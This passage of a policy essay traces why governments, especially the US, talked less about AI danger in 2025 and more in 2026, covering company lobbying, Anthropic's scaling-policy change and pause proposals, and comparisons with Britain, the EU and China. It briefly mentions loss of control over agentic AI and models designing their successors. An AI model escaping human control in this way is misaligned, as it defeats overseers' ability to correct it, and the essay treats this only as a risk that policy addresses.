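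R1 did give people a new argument, which they used for different purposes. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote in the company's submission to the White House that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He wanted relief from state laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted work, without which, he warned, the race was "effectively over". Anthropic (2025) tested R1 and found that it would answer most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user plainly meant harm. The company didn't think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security directly, but it concluded that the government must be able to examine such models quickly. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before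 DeepSeek was well known.

American chip policy is evidence against the DeepSeek explanation. Anthropic asked Trump to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which is weak at the first stage of training but very good at generating the large amounts of text that newer training methods need. By December 2025 he had allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. A government worried mainly about R1 would probably have restricted chip sales instead.

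The change of government fits the timing in the United States much better. But it doesn't explain why the same president arranged reviews of new models in 2026, or why governments that had not changed hands also talked less about danger.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Lobbying would explain the change if official policy came to resemble what companies had requested. The message's senders would be the source of the change if they dropped the safety half from their own texts before governments dropped it from theirs. The submissions for the Action Plan, which were due by 15 March 2025, are good evidence on both explanations. More than 10,000 people and organisations made submissions, and Just Security listed the leading AI companies, business groups, think tanks and civil liberties groups among them.

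Altman's 2024 article asked for global norms with a focus on safety, and for a continuing dialogue with China. OpenAI's submission kept his division of the world into democratic and authoritarian AI but dropped the dialogue. Lehane put China in a tier of countries that should have no access to "democratic AI systems". He wanted a federal office, perhaps a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, to work with companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, companies would get protection from state laws on frontier models. He named cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as risks, but not loss of control.

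Altman began scaling back his safety proposals well before Trump's election, and the largest cut, from licensing to norms, came under Biden. In May 2023 he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. By July 2024 he was asking for norms. That October, the Center for AI Policy complained in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that his agenda had contained no concrete safety proposals.

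Anthropic's case is different. Amodei had written in 2024 about a coalition of democracies, whereas in its submission Anthropic supported "America's dominance and leadership" and hoped that the country would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". It also asked for 50 extra gigawatts of electric power for AI by 2027. But it asked for more safety work than Amodei had in his pages on the coalition. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test models. It disclosed that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers to test for them.

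Anthropic narrowed the range of dangers it discussed. It came closest to raising loss of control in the last item of a list about guarding laboratories, a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the submission wished the company had admitted that things could go wrong by accident, even with no evil person involved. Neither company proposed using any of the lead to take precautions.

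Both submissions came after Trump's January order and Vance's speech in Paris. Lehane opened by quoting the order and cited the speech in his first paragraph, and Anthropic borrowed the word "dominance". In the spring of 2025 the companies were adapting to the government at least as much as it was adapting to them.

The policies that followed resemble the requests. OpenAI had proposed that the reimagined institute compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign models, and help with technical standards. The list of tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI in June included all three. OpenAI also wanted Washington to override state laws, though Lehane noted that this would take an act of Congress. In December, Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order.

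Safety proposals also made it into the Action Plan, which recommended testing for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The same phrase appears in Anthropic's submission, and Anthropic said afterwards that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own, though it still wanted stricter export controls and a federal transparency standard. *FMF Response* (2025), from the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, also focused on the most serious risks to national security and public safety. The senders' lobbying thus seems to have weakened the case for binding rules while helping to preserve voluntary testing. The shared wording doesn't prove influence, however, because Biden's memorandum had already ordered similar tests.

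The companies also lost some arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to keep a version of Biden's last rule on chip exports, though OpenAI wanted it looser and Anthropic wanted it stricter. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

Submissions from March cannot have caused a repeal in January, even though Lehane told Fox Business that he found the administration "incredibly accessible" (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). If lobbying contributed to the repeal, it more likely came from people who had never accepted the safety half of the message. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for example, endorsed Trump in July 2024, partly because they disliked Biden's approach to AI.

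By October 2025 little friction remained between OpenAI and the White House. OpenAI (2025) listed chips, data, talent and energy as the things the country's lead depended on, and was pleased that the Action Plan had recognised them.

### The senders in 2026

Anthropic went further in cutting back its own commitments before it reversed direction. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training a model that reached certain dangerous abilities unless it could show that the model was safe. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with a more flexible one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

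In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay, mainly if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. It would then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This applies Aschenbrenner's idea to a company and has the same weakness. Under this condition, a company that is unsure whether it is ahead has no duty to wait, and in a close race it will nearly always be unsure. Anthropic also promises to delay if every rival near the frontier can already show strong protections and Anthropic has to catch up.

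The company also gave a political reason. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it said that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group founded in Oxford, wrote that it first judged the change rather harshly because it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. On closer reading, the group valued the new risk reports but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

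Less than four months later, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and that it expected to use that option itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published on 4 June, reports that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added in May. It warns that AI systems might eventually design their own successors and that people could lose control of them. Anthropic said a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. Somebody would also have to decide what starts and ends the pause. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead.

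That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asked for binding rules at home. He described Anthropic's earlier requests, such as transparency laws, as inadequate but apparently "all that was possible" at the time. Now he wanted outside experts to test every model above a certain size for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Unlike his 2024 essay, this proposal would pass the test of delay.

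He also kept the race half of the message, and if anything made it stronger. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, so he still wanted democracies to deny chips to their adversaries. A critic of Amodei's plan for an entente, writing in Current Affairs, called this kind of thinking "shockingly simplistic" and said it divided the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

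Some doubted that Anthropic was sincere. Outlook Business reported that David Sacks summed up its position as "you want the government to save us from... you", and that Gary Marcus thought the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to use. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share listing only days earlier. The suspicion has some basis, because a promise to pause if everybody else does requires nothing of Anthropic until everybody else agrees. It applies less to Amodei's proposal for testing, under which a regulator could block an Anthropic model regardless of what its rivals were doing.

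Other company leaders moved in the same direction. In June, Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders, according to Fortune (2026). A conservative-leaning think tank helped organise the letter. On 28 July, staff of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures that day, and the number soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but not to slow it yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier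 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The day after it was published, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

If governments dropped the safety half because the message's senders had trimmed it, they should have taken it up again once the senders restored it. The order of events in 2026 only weakly supports this explanation. White House officials were already drafting their order on model reviews in the spring, before Anthropic's June proposals. The September accord did follow the staff statement, but it includes nothing that would let anyone slow frontier AI development.

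### Where officials had learned to race

More basically, officials may not have taken the race half from this message at all, since most of them had heard it years before. China set its 2030 goal in 2017, and Trump's first order on AI, in February 2019, was titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It said the country should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The commissioners also wanted better testing of AI systems and a commitment from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but they did not suggest giving up any of the lead to achieve either.

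Biden's officials thought in similar terms. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the government restricted the sale of such chips to China.

Altman used some of this older material himself. According to Ma, Altman's 2024 article cited China's goal for 2030 and Putin's remark about ruling the world. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* called the argument "not new" but found his recommendations more detailed than before.

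The 2024 writers did add AGI to the older idea of a race over a broad technology with many uses. They described a system that might arrive within a few years and settle the contest. This makes their influence easier to trace. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI in November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's manuscript and a month after Amodei's essay. It asked for long government contracts and priority in supplies, but included no safety programme. The commission is the official body most likely to have taken the race half of the message and left the rest, though it only advises Congress.

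The Trump administration's 2025 texts show much less of this influence. The Action Plan doesn't discuss AGI, and it treats exports of American AI as one of the main ways to win. Amodei objected to that approach in June 2026. He thought AI was more like nuclear weapons, and that it was a mistake to treat it as one of the "instruments of trade policy" for spreading one's own technology around the world. His objection suggests that officials had not learned about the race from him.

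The message may have mattered more among people around the government. In October 2024 Tegmark saw the entente strategy gaining support among national security specialists, AI safety researchers and technologists, some of whom privately called it "crush China". Officials who already wanted to race surely found it useful that people known for worrying about AI agreed with them.

### Britain, the EU and China

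If the search for growth caused the change, it should have been slower and wider than if an American election caused it. Governments would have softened their rules whoever was in power, and most of all where the economy was weak. In 2024 the American economy grew by about 2.8 per cent, and the British and eurozone economies each grew by about 1 per cent.

The pursuit of economic growth explains Britain's change fairly well. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but its first aim was growth. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release and Trump's inauguration, Prime Minister Keir Starmer adopted a plan of 50 recommendations for using AI to strengthen the economy. The plan's author, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, also recommended that the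 AI Safety Institute keep growing. The focus on growth can explain why the promised law did not appear in 2025, but the institute's change of name, three days after Vance's speech, looks more like a response to Washington.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in September 2024 that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The European Union nevertheless kept its AI Act, and the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The code of practice that helps developers comply lists loss of control as one of four risks that the most capable models could pose. Officials published the code in the same month as the American plan, which left out loss of control.

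The EU did postpone another part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Those rules affect ordinary European businesses. The EU did not postpone the rules for the most capable models, which mostly affect American companies. This fits a government seeking growth better than one trying to win a race to AGI, which would have eased the rules on its frontier developers first.

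China wants to lead in AI and has had no change of government, yet its officials talk about safety more than they used to. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities. A national framework published that September made preventing loss of control one of its principles, more than a year before the essay in Qiushi. Since 2023, companies have also needed a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, although the assessors look mainly for political content. The framework binds nobody, and the safety language may be self-interested, since a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down.

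| | Change of government | Loss of control in official texts of 2025 | Binding duties on frontier developers at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2025 | Missing from the Action Plan | None at federal level |
| Britain | July 2024 | Named by Kyle in February | None |
| European Union | New Commission in December 2024, same president | Listed in the code of practice | Yes |
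| China | None | Named in the September framework | Checks before release, mostly political |

All four governments wanted growth and knew about R1, so neither factor can explain why only the United States stopped naming loss of control as a risk. The United States had a new government that was hostile to the subject, but it also had the lead in AI and most of the leading companies. Comparing the four governments cannot show which of these mattered most.

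### Why the warning of 2023 faded too

The warnings of 2023 did not include the race message, yet they lasted no better than warnings that did, which suggests that the race message was not what weakened the safety half. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none of the leading laboratories did. The extinction statement in May came shortly before a burst of official activity, but the declaration that governments signed in Paris in February 2025 did not mention catastrophe.

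California's SB 1047 provides a test from before Trump's election. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The argument for it was based on catastrophic risk and did not depend on competition with a rival. OpenAI opposed it, Amodei had mixed feelings about it, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024.

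Amodei offers an explanation in his June 2026 essay. People who judged AI by what it could do in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, saw an ordinary technology, perhaps similar to a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, so most policymakers saw no reason to intervene. This account is convenient for him because it excuses Anthropic for asking for so little, but it fits the timing. Interest in severe risks declined while people waited for a harm they could see, and it recovered in 2026 after Mythos and the break-ins, under a president who had not changed his mind about the race. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei had still found it deeply unclear whether political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring.

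The lack of visible harm from AI would have weakened the safety half of the message even without a race. But it does not fully explain the change, because British and European officials continued to cite loss of control as a risk in 2025 with no more evidence than the Americans had.

### Few governments and many causes

Four governments are too few to separate this many causes, and they were not acting independently. British ministers watched Washington, Brussels faced American complaints about its rules, and Chinese officials presented their proposals partly as an alternative to American ones. The dates of documents are more useful than comparisons between countries, because they can rule out some explanations. The Republican platform promised the repeal before R1 was released, so R1 was not the reason for it. The British plan shows that Labour had turned to growth before Trump took office.

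The best test of the election's effect would be a comparison with a United States in which Harris had won, but nobody can make it. She had not promised to repeal Biden's order, so companies would probably still have had to report their safety tests after 20 January. R1 would have come out on the same day, and the same companies would have asked for power plants and relief from state laws. It is much less likely that Harris would have accepted delay, since she also called American leadership imperative. This suggests that the election explains the loss of the reporting duty and the silence about loss of control better than it explains the refusal to accept delay.

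Several of these causes also strengthened one another. Trump's victory gave lobbyists a friendlier audience, and R1 gave them a new example. The companies then adopted the government's language, so officials who wanted more caution had fewer well-known allies. A year later, Anthropic cited the political climate when it gave up its promise to pause on its own.

The same process can run in the other direction. After Mythos, the White House arranged reviews of new models, and company leaders then asked for stricter rules than Trump would accept.
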